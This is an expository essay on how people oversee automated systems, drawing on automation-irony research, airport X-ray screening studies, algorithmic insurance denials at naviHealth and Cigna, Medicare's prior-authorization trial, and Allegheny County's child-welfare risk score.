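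Freedom from machine pacing may bring little benefit by itself. Buchanan describes a 1950s experiment on an assembly line for a hospital appliance. In one phase, the company let the women work at their own speed instead of the conveyor's and changed nothing else, and this phase was unsuccessful.

The equipment also does not determine who controls the faults. In *The impact of new technology on job design and work organisation*, Burnes (1985) studied how firms introduced computer-controlled machine tools and emphasised the values, beliefs, self-interest and power of the people involved.

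### Watching a process that runs itself

The electronics operators still handled their machines every day. Around 1960, Tavistock researchers were also studying chemical plants and power stations, where, in Trist's words, the worker stood "outside the technology", adjusting, interpreting and monitoring.

Early results were encouraging. Buchanan describes a 1960 study in which Mann and Hoffman compared a highly automated power station with an older one. Operators in the new plant looked after boilers, turbines and electrical switching, which had been separate jobs, and they were more satisfied. Results for clerical work were more mixed. Mann and Williams found that when offices switched to electronic data processing, routine tasks disappeared, but workers and supervisors felt they had lost autonomy because the new system left less room for errors and variation in pace.

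Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied process operators, explained in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) why watching an automated process might be harder than it looks.

1. Designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable. But designers make mistakes too, and operators have to deal with the results.
2. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. The operator keeps the rest, which usually means checking that the system is working and taking over when it isn't.
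3. Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without practice. An experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may have become an inexperienced one.
4. The operator has to take over when something unusual has happened, and so needs more skill than in ordinary running. The operator also needs a current picture of the process, which takes time to build up.
5. Even a well-motivated person cannot watch a display on which almost nothing happens for much more than half an hour. An alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails.
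6. If the computer is there because it takes better decisions faster, the operator cannot check those decisions as they are made. The most the operator can do is judge whether the results look acceptable.

The most reliable systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. Bainbridge added that automatic control can hide a developing fault. A controller that compensates for a slow leak keeps the readings normal until it can no longer compensate, and the operator then faces a serious problem with little warning.

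The paper is a short piece of reasoning, and some of its steps have more support than others. Laboratory experiments on attention since the 1940s support the half-hour limit, though they used duller displays than those in most control rooms. The loss of skill was largely an inference in 1983, but researchers have since measured something like it in doctors. Bainbridge also remarked that automated plants of the time relied on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have that experience.

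Not every step applies to office review. Someone checking a report can generally put it aside for an hour, unlike a control-room operator facing a runaway reaction. But the last step applies fully. Employers often bring in an AI system because it can read more than a person can, so the reviewer cannot repeat the reading and can only judge whether the answer seems plausible.

Bainbridge suggested that operators should control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that was impossible. Training should teach general strategies, since operators can't rehearse faults that nobody has foreseen. Making operators write down readings was a poor way to keep them attentive, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Making a reviewer tick a box to confirm a check has the same weakness.

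### Automating and informating

Shoshana Zuboff's *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) describes operators going through this change. Zuboff interviewed and observed people at length in several workplaces, including American pulp and paper mills that were installing computer control. The older operators had relied on their senses to follow the process. They judged pulp by touch, and one could tell how a boiler was running from its sound and the colour of its fire. Now they sat in a control room and read numbers from a screen, and at first many doubted that the numbers stood for anything real.

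Zuboff argued that the technology could be used in two ways. It could automate the work by building the operators' knowledge into the machine, so that running the mill took less skill. It could also produce information about the work, which Zuboff called informating, because a computer that controls a process records it in more detail than anyone on the floor could see. Operators who learned to interpret the data could understand the mill as a whole, and some came to understand it better than before.

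At one mill, operators received current figures on the cost of what they were using and tried out cheaper ways of running the process. This made some managers uneasy, because part of their authority had rested on knowing things operators did not. Zuboff thought many companies would therefore stop at automating. The evidence comes from interviews and observation, with no measured comparison between mills that informated and mills that did not. It is better evidence that companies have a choice than of how much informating benefits them.

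Zuboff's mills suggest that Bainbridge's argument needs qualifying. Screen work weakens the old skill, but it can build a new one if operators have the data, the training, a reason to experiment and permission to act on what they learn. Mumford (2006), in *The story of socio-technical design*, draws a related distinction between semi-autonomous groups, which have the authority to decide but may lack the information, and self-managing groups, which have both.

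### Cherns's principles and the evidence for them

Albert Cherns, an associate of the Tavistock Institute, condensed the sociotechnical work into nine principles in 1976, and Mumford explains each one. The workplace examples below are illustrations, and the last column gives the closest evidence from the studies of mines, factories and control rooms.

| Principle | What it could mean at work | Evidence |
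|---|---|---|
| Compatibility: design by the same methods you want people to work by | Weavers help to plan their own groups | Case studies only |
| Minimal critical specification: lay down no more than is essential | Managers set the output target, and the group decides who does what | Confectionery experiment: more satisfaction, no clear gain in performance |
| Variance control: correct deviations as near their origin as possible | The operator fixes a faulty machine without waiting for an engineer | Electronics study: less downtime, mainly on unpredictable machines |
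| Multifunctionality: people have more skills than the day requires | A warp fitter can also weave when a colleague is ill | Durham panels: less absence under strain, little extra output |
| Boundary location: divide teams where the work has a natural break | One group weaves and maintains the same block of looms | Ahmedabad, where pay changed too |
| Information: send it first to those who must act on it | Operators see fault figures before managers do | Zuboff's observations |
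| Support congruence: other arrangements reward the behaviour you want | A team that must cooperate shares a bonus | Mining cases, with no separate test of pay |
| Human values: jobs offer learning, decisions and social support | Operators learn to diagnose faults as well as report them | Higher satisfaction in both Sheffield studies |
| Incompletion: design never ends | Managers and staff revisit the jobs when a new machine arrives | The decline of group working in Ahmedabad's ordinary sheds |

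Variance control has the best experimental support for improving performance, but only where there is variance to control. The confectionery experiment supports the idea that letting a group organise its own work makes jobs more satisfying. The evidence for most of the other principles comes from cases in which several things changed at once. Buchanan had students run a simulated table-mat factory, some with conventional job descriptions and some in groups without a fixed structure. The unstructured groups performed better, but a classroom game provides little evidence about what happens after years in a job.

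Cherns revised the list in 1987. One addition was that people who need equipment or materials to do their work should have the authority to obtain them, so an operator could, for example, order a spare part without a manager's signature. Clegg, one of the Sheffield psychologists, expanded the principles to nineteen in 2000. Two of these were that a system should make problems visible, for instance by showing an operator that a reading has begun to drift, and that employers should evaluate a new design after introducing it. The additions are sensible, but nobody has tested the whole set against an alternative.

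Few companies kept to the principles for long. Mumford, who spent decades applying them to office computer systems, writes that interest faded in the 1980s and 1990s as firms turned to lean production and cost cutting. Managers tended to see bureaucracy as safer. Some of the designs had also delivered less than their advocates promised, as the confectionery results show.

Buchanan lists the conditions that Philip Herbst, who studied one of the Durham coal-face teams in detail, set for using such groups elsewhere. The work must form a whole that the group can complete, it must have clear boundaries, and control must apply to things that people can observe and measure, such as output and quality. The last condition is easy to meet for a stopped loom, but usually not for a knife that an airport screener misses.

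## Airport X-ray screening

An airport screener looks at X-ray images of passengers' bags and decides whether each bag can go through or needs a closer search. The work is partly machine-paced, since bags arrive on a belt while their owners wait. Each image stays on the screen until the screener decides, but many airports allow only about 15 seconds. Screeners have a constant small incentive to approve bags, because searching a harmless one immediately delays the queue and missing a weapon does not. They almost never see a real weapon.

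### Why people miss rare targets

In 2005 the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search artificial baggage images. When half the images contained a target, people missed 7% of targets. When only 1% did, they missed 30%, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) recounts. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect, where prevalence is the share of images that contain a target.

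Part of the explanation is that people change how much evidence they require. Suppose a blurred shape is 20 times as likely to appear in a bag with a weapon as in a bag without one. If half of all bags contain weapons, a bag with that shape has a 95% chance of containing one. If 1% do, the chance is about 17%. Someone who only wanted to be right as often as possible would report the shape in the first case and ignore it in the second. Airports have a different goal, because missing a weapon is far worse than opening a harmless bag.

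People also search less when targets are rare. Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019), in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, report that searchers then look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there. They find fewer targets and raise fewer false alarms. Some misses may be errors in pressing the button rather than in searching, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people can get into the habit of pressing "absent" too quickly.

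Even after training, airport screeners detect banned objects better when those objects are more common. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a test in which newly trained screeners searched five sets of images. Banned objects were plentiful in the fourth set and rare in the others. The screeners detected them better in the fourth set, and some of the improvement carried over to the fifth.

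How often an item appears also affects how likely people are to spot it. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a screening game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who reliably catches an AI system's usual mistakes could similarly overlook an unusual one.

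### When the machine sets the pace

Experiments on factory inspection suggest that control over the pace helps inspectors find defects. In 1975 McFarling and Heimstra had people inspect 255 slides of printed circuits. Those who worked at their own speed found more defects than those whose slides changed automatically. But inspectors who control the pace can slow down, so the extra time, rather than the control itself, might account for the result.

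Eskew and Riche (1982), in *Pacing and Locus of Control in Quality Control Inspection*, dealt with this by pairing each self-paced inspector with someone who saw the same circuits at the same speed but could not change it. Schlegel and Beneke (1986), in *A study of self-paced and machine-paced inspection*, report that Eskew and Riche's self-paced inspectors still did better. In Eskew and Riche's own summary, however, self-paced inspectors who generally felt in control of events in their lives raised fewer false alarms than those who did not, and the reverse was true among machine-paced inspectors.

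Schlegel and Beneke ran their own experiment with twelve students, who judged whether crosses on a screen had flaws. Students who set their own pace were right 94% of the time. Those who saw each cross for one second were right 90% of the time, and 85% when they saw it for half a second. When students looked for only one kind of flaw, one second was enough and pacing made almost no difference. When they looked for three, the one-second group scored 86%, while self-paced students scored 90 to 94% and took an average of about 1.4 seconds. With six students in each group, the figures are rough, but they suggest that self-pacing helps by letting people spend longer on harder searches.

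### Limits on time at the screen

People can also become worse at detection the longer they watch, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Early research was on radar operators, who had to notice brief signals, and later experiments often found a decline after about 15 minutes. An X-ray image stays on the screen, so a screener whose attention lapses for a moment can look again.

Under European Union rules, screeners of cabin baggage should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes and then do something else for at least ten. Checkpoints comply by rotating staff between positions, according to CASRA (2018), an airport-security research centre in Zurich. After reviewing images, a screener might search passengers or help them unload their belongings. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, write that the limit did not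 come from research on X-ray images. They think it came from the vigilance experiments, but their source is a conversation with an airport security expert.

Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger's *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (2020) tested the 20-minute limit in a laboratory. Some professional screeners worked for an hour without stopping, and others took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes. Neither group's performance declined, but the screeners without breaks felt slightly more distress.

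Buser and colleagues then ran a four-month trial at an international airport. They let 22 screeners in a quiet room work for up to an hour and stop earlier if they felt tired, while 19 others kept to about 20 minutes. The long sessions averaged 35 minutes. The two groups found 85.5% and 85.7% of the test threats, and the longer sessions caused no more distress. In the long-session group, detection declined over a session only when screeners were getting through images quickly. Meuter and Lacherez found the same pattern in an earlier airport study. Among screeners who handled more than 5.4 images a minute, detection fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30, which more than doubled the share of threats they missed.

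In the four-month trial, screeners also decided faster and rejected fewer bags as a session went on. Exhaustion alone would not explain why they sped up. Buser and colleagues prefer Rubinstein's theory that people unconsciously save effort by searching less, especially when there is a lot to search. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, reviewers of AI drafts similarly read less as their queue grows.

The trial undermines the case for stopping at exactly 20 minutes, and Buser and colleagues suggest considering 30 or 40. It does not support requiring an hour of screening, because the screeners could leave when they wanted to, and having that choice may have helped keep them alert. They said that continuing became difficult after about 39 minutes on average, and that about 32 was ideal.

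### Planted threats

Because real weapons are so rare, many airports use threat image projection, software that inserts a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a randomly chosen passenger's bag. According to Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, the screener sees a message after finding or missing the planted threat. If the screener rejects a bag without one, a message reports that no threat was planted, since the suspicious object may be real. Together with undercover tests, the inserted images raise the prevalence of threats to about 2 to 4%.

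The idea has some laboratory support. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including making people answer more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. An airport that plants threats in 2 to 4% of images shows them at a low, steady rate rather than in bursts, so this result is only indirect evidence for the routine practice. The four-month trial does not settle the matter either, because both groups saw planted threats.

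Planted threats are more clearly useful as a measurement, provided there are enough of them. Airports usually assess only screeners who have seen at least 20 in six months. If a screener's true detection rate is 87%, the typical sampling error over 20 images is

√(0.87 × 0.13 / 20) ≈ 7.5 percentage points

so one screener could easily score 80% and an equally good colleague 95%. Over 300 images the error falls to about two points. The score also leaves out false alarms, so a screener could improve it by rejecting more bags of every kind. An employer who planted a dangerous command among a coding agent's requests would need to allow for the same two problems.

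### Remote rooms and second searches

Some airports send X-ray images to a separate room, away from the noise and waiting passengers at the checkpoint. *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) compared the two settings at a European airport where 1,482 screeners worked in both. Over two years, they judged 642,035 planted threats. They missed about 13% at the checkpoint and 1.14 percentage points fewer in the remote room, a relative reduction of 8.7%.

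Screeners in the remote room found threats slightly faster, but spent about 0.6 seconds longer on images where they missed one. Latscha and colleagues suggest that, without a queue in front of them, screeners were more willing to reject a bag. They had no data on false alarms, so they could not tell whether screeners saw better or just became more suspicious. The rooms may also have differed in other ways, such as lighting. Detection still declined over a session in the remote room, and remote work makes rotation harder because the other jobs are at the checkpoint. Individual screeners differed much more than the two rooms did, so Latscha and colleagues expect better selection and training to help more.

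Airports already have a second person check bags, but mainly those that the first screener rejected. The second person opens the bag or tests it for traces of explosives. This corrects false alarms, but to catch missed threats, someone would have to look again at the bags that the first screener cleared.

If two people each missed 30% of threats independently, both would miss only 9%. Their misses are unlikely to be independent, though, because a well-hidden knife is hard for anyone to spot and both people expect a harmless bag. In experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, having two people search together was one of the remedies that failed. Research on mammograms is more favourable to second readers. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that a single reader did not detect more than two readers did, even with known targets inserted.

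### Screeners with automatic detection

Explosives detectors can mark suspicious areas on X-ray images, and the screener then decides whether the alarm is right. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested how professional screeners used a simulated detector. It marked 48 of 64 bombs and gave 32 incorrect alarms. For one group, all the incorrect alarms fell on harmless bags. For another, they fell on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the image. The last group got a mixture.

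The screeners kept looking when the detector gave no alarm. They found 90 to 93% of the bombs (58 to 60 of 64). The detector flagged only 48, so the screeners must have found at least ten of the 16 it missed. They could also tell most correct alarms from incorrect ones, and Huegli and colleagues saw no sign of complacency. That may be because the detector was visibly unreliable, since only 48 of its 80 alarms were correct.

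Misplaced alarms did more harm. Screeners who saw them found about 8 percentage points fewer knives than those whose false alarms were all on harmless bags. The explosives alarms had apparently drawn their attention away from the knives. Huegli and colleagues recommend searching every bag with an alarm by hand and still having a screener inspect the image for other threats. They expect misplaced alarms to do more damage at airports, where threats are rarer than in the test, which had weapons or bombs in 24% of its images.

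As detectors improve, a person has less to add. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, had 18 graduate students search subway baggage with an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Zhou measured how well they separated dangerous bags from safe ones with

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

where H is the share of dangerous bags they reported, FA is the share of safe bags they wrongly reported, and z converts each share to a position on the normal curve. With simple "danger" and "safe" messages, the students and the aid together scored about 70% higher than the least reliable aid alone, but only 11% higher than the most reliable one. When the 90% aid also gave graded warnings, they scored 1.87, below the 2.56 that the aid would have scored by itself. There were only six students at each level, and Zhou had excluded one participant for being less accurate than the aid,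 which would tend to flatter the human contribution.

In another of Zhou's conditions, the aid hid the bags it judged safe. Of every 100 bags, 30 were dangerous. An aid with 90% reliability would hide three of these from the students, and one with 70% reliability would hide nine. Students with the 70% aid called this unacceptable, while those with the 90% aid were willing to let it clear bags for them.

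In January 2026, Fraport's *AI for Monitoring Aviation Security* reported that Frankfurt Airport had become the first in Europe to regularly use software that detects prohibited items automatically. According to Bielby (2026), the software runs on more than 50 scanners, and staff make the final decisions. In April, Smiths Detection (2026), a manufacturer of such systems, said that a European certification had cleared the way for "alarm-only screening", in which screeners look only at bags that the software flags.

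In an invented example, 100 of 100,000 bags contain a threat. A detector that catches 90% of threats and flags 5% of harmless bags would send screeners 90 dangerous bags and 4,995 harmless ones. Threats would make up 1.8% of the bags screeners saw instead of 0.1%, so the low-prevalence effect should weaken. But ten threats would pass without human inspection, and screeners would lose the chance to find what the detector missed, as they did in the experiment by Huegli and colleagues.

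The remaining work may also be harder. Simpson, who directs training at Smiths Detection, writes in *Improving Security Training Through Real-World Image Interpretation* that screeners are increasingly needed only when the system is uncertain. Bainbridge's argument about skill applies here, since those screeners would practise less on ordinary bags and face more of the difficult ones. CASRA's *Experiment on how APIDS affect image analysis* (2025) used eye-tracking to study how automatic detection changes the way screeners search, but CASRA announced it before analysing the data.

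### Known threats and quick feedback

Screeners have advantages that many reviewers of AI output lack. They learn a defined set of prohibited items, whereas an expert reading a 50-page report has no list of the errors it might contain. Screeners also find out within seconds whether they caught a planted item, and when they reject a bag, a colleague can open it to check whether it was harmless. They rarely learn about real threats they miss, but their results on planted items give them some idea of how well they are doing.

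Testing also takes little time when each decision is made in seconds. In the four-month trial, screeners spent less than four seconds on an average image. If 3% of images contain a planted threat, a screener sees 20 of them in about 667 images, or roughly 40 minutes of viewing. An expert who needs four hours for each report would take about 2,700 hours, well over a year of full-time work, to see 20 planted errors at the same rate.

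## Insurance reviewers measured against a prediction

naviHealth, which manages care for US health insurers, reportedly scored its staff on how closely patients' nursing home stays matched a computer's forecast. Nobody knew whether the forecast was right for a particular patient, so an employee who departed from it for a good reason looked the same as one who made a mistake. Airports, by contrast, score screeners on planted threats, where the employer knows the right answer.

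naviHealth works for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternatives to traditional Medicare, which is the federal insurance for people who are 65 or over or have disabilities. Some members leave hospital too weak to go home and spend a few weeks in a skilled nursing facility. The plan pays only while they need skilled care every day and can't practically get it elsewhere, so someone has to keep deciding whether to go on paying. naviHealth took on this work for UnitedHealthcare, the country's largest health insurer, in July 2019. The insurer's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, bought naviHealth in 2020 and, according to Becker’s Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024.

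### What nH Predict forecasts and who decides

naviHealth's forecasting tool, nH Predict, matches a patient with earlier patients of similar age, diagnosis and health. From what happened to them, as KFF Health News describes it, an algorithm forecasts what kind of care the new patient will need and for how long. The database covers about six million patients, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. Such a forecast is at best a typical figure. If similar patients stayed about 20 days, some probably left after 12 and others needed 35.

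UnitedHealth described who makes coverage decisions in a court filing, *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, deal with patients and nursing homes. They can approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator can't tell whether the plan should pay, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, licensed physicians who review the patient's clinical information and decide. On paper this design is cautious, because only a doctor can deny care, which is the decision that might hurt the patient.

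### How a target removes the choice

In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that naviHealth required case managers to keep stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected, and later within 1%, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists in *STAT’s ‘Denied by AI’ series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). Employees who did not follow the predictions almost exactly risked being fired, according to STAT's summary of the series, *Denied by AI*, on the Online Journalism Awards site.

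Suppose a coordinator has 50 patients, each with a forecast of 20 days. The total is 1,000 days, so a 1% margin is ten days. One patient still can't stand unaided on day 18, and the coordinator thinks they need ten days beyond the forecast. The coordinator can approve those days, but doing so uses up the margin for all 50 patients. To stay within the margin after that, the coordinator has to offset any other slow recovery by sending someone else home early.

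The coordinator could refer the case to a medical director instead. But STAT reported that these doctors deferred to the algorithm even when employees argued that a patient needed more time. A coordinator who has seen that happen a few times will expect a referral to end the stay anyway, so the easiest course is to say nothing and prepare the patient to leave on day 20. The coordinator still has the authority to approve a longer stay, but using it has become risky.

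A target this narrow would catch even a perfect reviewer. Assume that the forecasts are right on average, and that the time patients really need varies around them with a standard deviation of eight days. Over 50 patients the total would typically vary by

8 × √50 ≈ 57 days

or 5.7% of the 1,000 forecast. A coordinator who judged every case correctly would land within 3% about 40% of the time and within 1% only about 14% of the time. Over 5,000 patients the variations largely cancel out, and correct decisions would meet the 1% target about 92% of the time. So the target might do little harm as a check on the whole company, if the forecasts are unbiased, but an individual could rarely meet it honestly. STAT called it an overall target, but also described pressure on individual employees.

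Such a target also produces data that seem to support it. If staff send patients home on the predicted day because of the target, the records will show an accurate forecast and few overrides. A prediction alone doesn't have this effect. Child-welfare screeners, for example, often overruled the risk score they were given.

naviHealth told STAT's reporters, Ross and Herman, that the tool "is not used to make coverage determinations". It described nH Predict as a guide for telling families and care providers what help a patient may need, and said that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan. UnitedHealth maintains in its filing that a physician reviews each case individually before any denial.

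These replies and STAT's account could both be accurate. A tool that never issues a denial can still determine when stays end if employees expect to be fired for departing from its predictions, so how managers used the target matters more than how the algorithm works.

Denials rose after naviHealth arrived. A news report on file with the North Dakota Legislature (2025) summarises a US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay went from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. For skilled nursing homes, the rate rose ninefold. But the new reviewers came with the new tool, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the rise was due to the forecast and how much to a stricter company. The figures also seem to cover requests for advance approval, whereas the reported target was for the length of stays.

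### Signing denials in batches

According to a 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, doctors at Cigna, another large insurer, denied claims without seeing the patient's file. The process used PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, a list of the illnesses for which Cigna will pay for certain tests and treatments. An algorithm picks out claims that don't match the list, and the company's doctors sign the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of work in total.

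One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. Reading each file for five minutes would have taken about 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work. Every month the doctors received a scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared.

Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, defended it on cost grounds. A nurse and a doctor handle an ordinary denial, which can cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna used to pay many small claims without question. In 2014 its officials considered adding a nerve test to the list. They estimated this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. The plan saved money only if nobody read the files, because a proper review of each claim would have cost more than that.

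Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it had created PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to elaborate. It also said that these reviews take place after treatment, so patients may be left with a bill but don't go without care. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, disputed the explanation that PxDx was meant to speed up payment, since Cigna had already been paying the claims that PxDx went on to deny.

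A rule can reasonably settle cheap, routine claims, and the people who wrote Cigna's list had to make medical judgments. But that means they made the decision, and the signature only makes it look as if a second doctor had considered the patient. naviHealth's coordinators, by contrast, knew their patients but reportedly risked their jobs by acting on what they knew.

### Why successful appeals don't reveal the error rate

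The families suing UnitedHealth allege that patients who appealed denials won about 90% of the time, and that only about 0.2% appealed. Potter, a critic of the industry, traces the often-quoted "90% error rate" for nH Predict to this allegation.

On these figures, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals, of which 18 would succeed. Perhaps 9,000 of the denials were wrong, and patients appealed at the same rate whether they had a good case or not. But perhaps only 1,000 were wrong, and patients with a good case were about 80 times as likely to appeal. Both assumptions produce the same 18 successes and two failures. If a is the share of denials that patients appeal, r the share of appeals that succeed and u the share of unappealed denials that were wrong, then, counting each reversal as an error,

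error rate = a × r + (1 − a) × u = 0.0018 + 0.998u

so almost everything depends on u, which the appeals do not measure.

People with a clear-cut case and a relative to help them are more likely to appeal, which would make 90% an overestimate. But patients with dementia may not appeal even when their case is strong. A reversal doesn't always mean the reviewer made a mistake, because the patient's doctor may have sent new records. A failed appeal doesn't prove the denial was right, either. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician. He lost an internal appeal because no earlier record showed a deficiency, but an outside reviewer later found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

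Figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole are more informative because more people appealed. Potter reports that the plans denied 3.2 million requests in 2023, that patients appealed about 12% of the denials, and that more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. That is over 300,000 reversals, nearly one in ten denials. Since most of the other denials were never reviewed, the true share of mistakes could be much higher. An insurer could estimate that share by having independent doctors decide a random sample of denied cases without telling them the original decision.

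### The lawsuits and state laws

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023, UnitedHealth that November and Humana, another naviHealth client, in December, according to Georgetown Law's litigation tracker. All three insurers were still fighting the cases in late September 2026. The first plaintiff named in the UnitedHealth case is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. The insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and the family then paid for nearly a year of care until Lokken died.

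In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the contract claims proceed. The insurer's plan documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions, and the case now depends on whether it kept that promise. In *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), a magistrate judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents, dating back to November 2017, on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators and medical directors. The magistrate judge did not require the source code for nH Predict, and left open whether UnitedHealth had used the tool to decide coverage. In August 2026 the parties were still disputing whether UnitedHealth had raised one of its defences too late.

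Many states already required a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejected it on medical grounds. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" software would struggle to meet its rule that they be objective and flexible. By early 2026, newer laws in Washington, Texas and Arizona barred AI alone from denying care as medically unnecessary, according to Artificer Health's *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox*. A doctor signing 50 denials in ten seconds could arguably satisfy such a law unless it also specifies what the clinician must examine.

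### Medicare's trial of AI-assisted approval

Traditional Medicare has rarely required doctors to get approval before treating a patient. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, began a six-year trial of requiring prior approval in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The trial, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), covers 13 services, including epidural steroid injections for back pain. Private contractors review the requests and may use AI, but a clinician must review every denial.

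The contractors earn a share of what Medicare saves when it doesn't pay for a requested service, but they lose that payment if the patient wins an appeal (Hanson 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*). If patients appealed and won as often as they do in Medicare Advantage, a contractor would lose its payment on only about one denial in ten. CMS also cuts the pay of contractors with low quality scores, but only by 5 to 10%, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that opposes the trial's design and sued for its records.

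Early results differed sharply between contractors. In Texas, about 62% of requests were approved on first submission and 84% after a physician's review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. More than half of the requests that failed at first succeeded later, which suggests that the doctors there were not just signing off on the initial decisions. In Washington, the contractor Virtix denied more requests than it approved in the first three months, and CMS wrote to it about "denial patterns that raise questions". Ohio's contractor, Innovaccer, warned before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request until the software was ready.

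Researchers at Minnesota and Brown universities published the first study of the trial's effects in October 2026, comparing the six states with the rest of the country over the first six months. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* reports that epidural injections fell by 15% and the other services by about 20%. Services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not decline, so the approval requirement is the likely cause. The researchers could not tell whether the treatments patients didn't receive would have been wasteful or necessary.

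The drop in injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second. Michael Barnett, one of the researchers, suggested that doctors "may be adapting rapidly to the new system". They may have learned how to document a request so that it passes, though contractors were also fixing technical faults. If doctors have mainly learned the paperwork, the trial could add work for them and for reviewers while changing little about who gets treated. CMS planned to start exempting doctors in July if contractors approved at least 90% of their requests, which would leave reviewers with fewer routine cases.

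Congress may stop the trial before its longer-term effects are clear. The Senate voted 50 to 46 in July against taking up a repeal, but a House committee had approved a ban on funding the trial a month earlier. The temporary spending law that has kept the trial running expires on 11 December 2026.

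## Child-welfare screeners who overruled a risk score

Hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, also work with a computer's prediction, but they have often overruled it. When someone reports that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect, the county's child-welfare agency either sends an investigator, which it calls screening in, or leaves the family alone. An investigation can distress a family that has done nothing wrong, and a child the agency overlooks may get hurt. Many calls are vague, and the agency can't investigate them all. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help staff decide which calls to screen in.

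### How the tool scored a call

The first version of the tool used county records about the people named in a call, including earlier contact with child welfare, criminal history, mental-health treatment and public assistance. One of its two statistical models estimated the chance that a child would enter foster care within two years if the agency investigated. The other estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if it didn't. The tool converted each estimate into a score from 1 to 20.

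Screeners saw only the highest score that any child in the report had on either model. Suppose one child scores 12 for foster care and 19 for a new report, and a brother scores 9 and 11. The screen shows 19. If any child's foster-care score was 18 or more, the screen also labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in", and the screener needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The call in the example doesn't get this label, despite the 19, because its highest foster-care score is 12.

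*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that screeners gathered information and made a recommendation before they ran the tool. A supervisor then read the report and the score and made the final decision. The law required the agency to investigate some calls, such as those about sexual abuse, whatever the score.

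In November 2018 the county switched to a second version, which dropped public assistance data and added birth records. That version was still in use when Cheng and colleagues published their study. According to *Predictive analytics in child welfare*, a blog post by CAI, a vendor, families later complained that medical diagnoses seemed to raise their scores, which led to a US Justice Department review in 2023. The Allegheny figures below all come from the first version.

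### A fault that produced wrong scores

After the launch, the county discovered that some database queries had been wrongly returning zeros, so screeners had seen incorrect scores for some families. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault to test whether screeners followed the displayed score. The researchers compared the displayed scores with the correct ones, which were recalculated later. If screeners had followed the displayed score blindly, calls with the same displayed score would have led to investigations equally often, whether that score was right or wrong.

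Screeners often noticed when a score was too low. Among calls that showed a score of 11 to 15, they sent investigators to almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and to about 30% of the others. Calls that should have had the mandatory label led to an investigation about equally often whatever the screen showed, even when the foster-care score was more than 12 points too low. Screeners were less good at noticing scores that were too high. They sent investigators to 66% of all calls with the mandatory label, and to 57% of those that had it by mistake.

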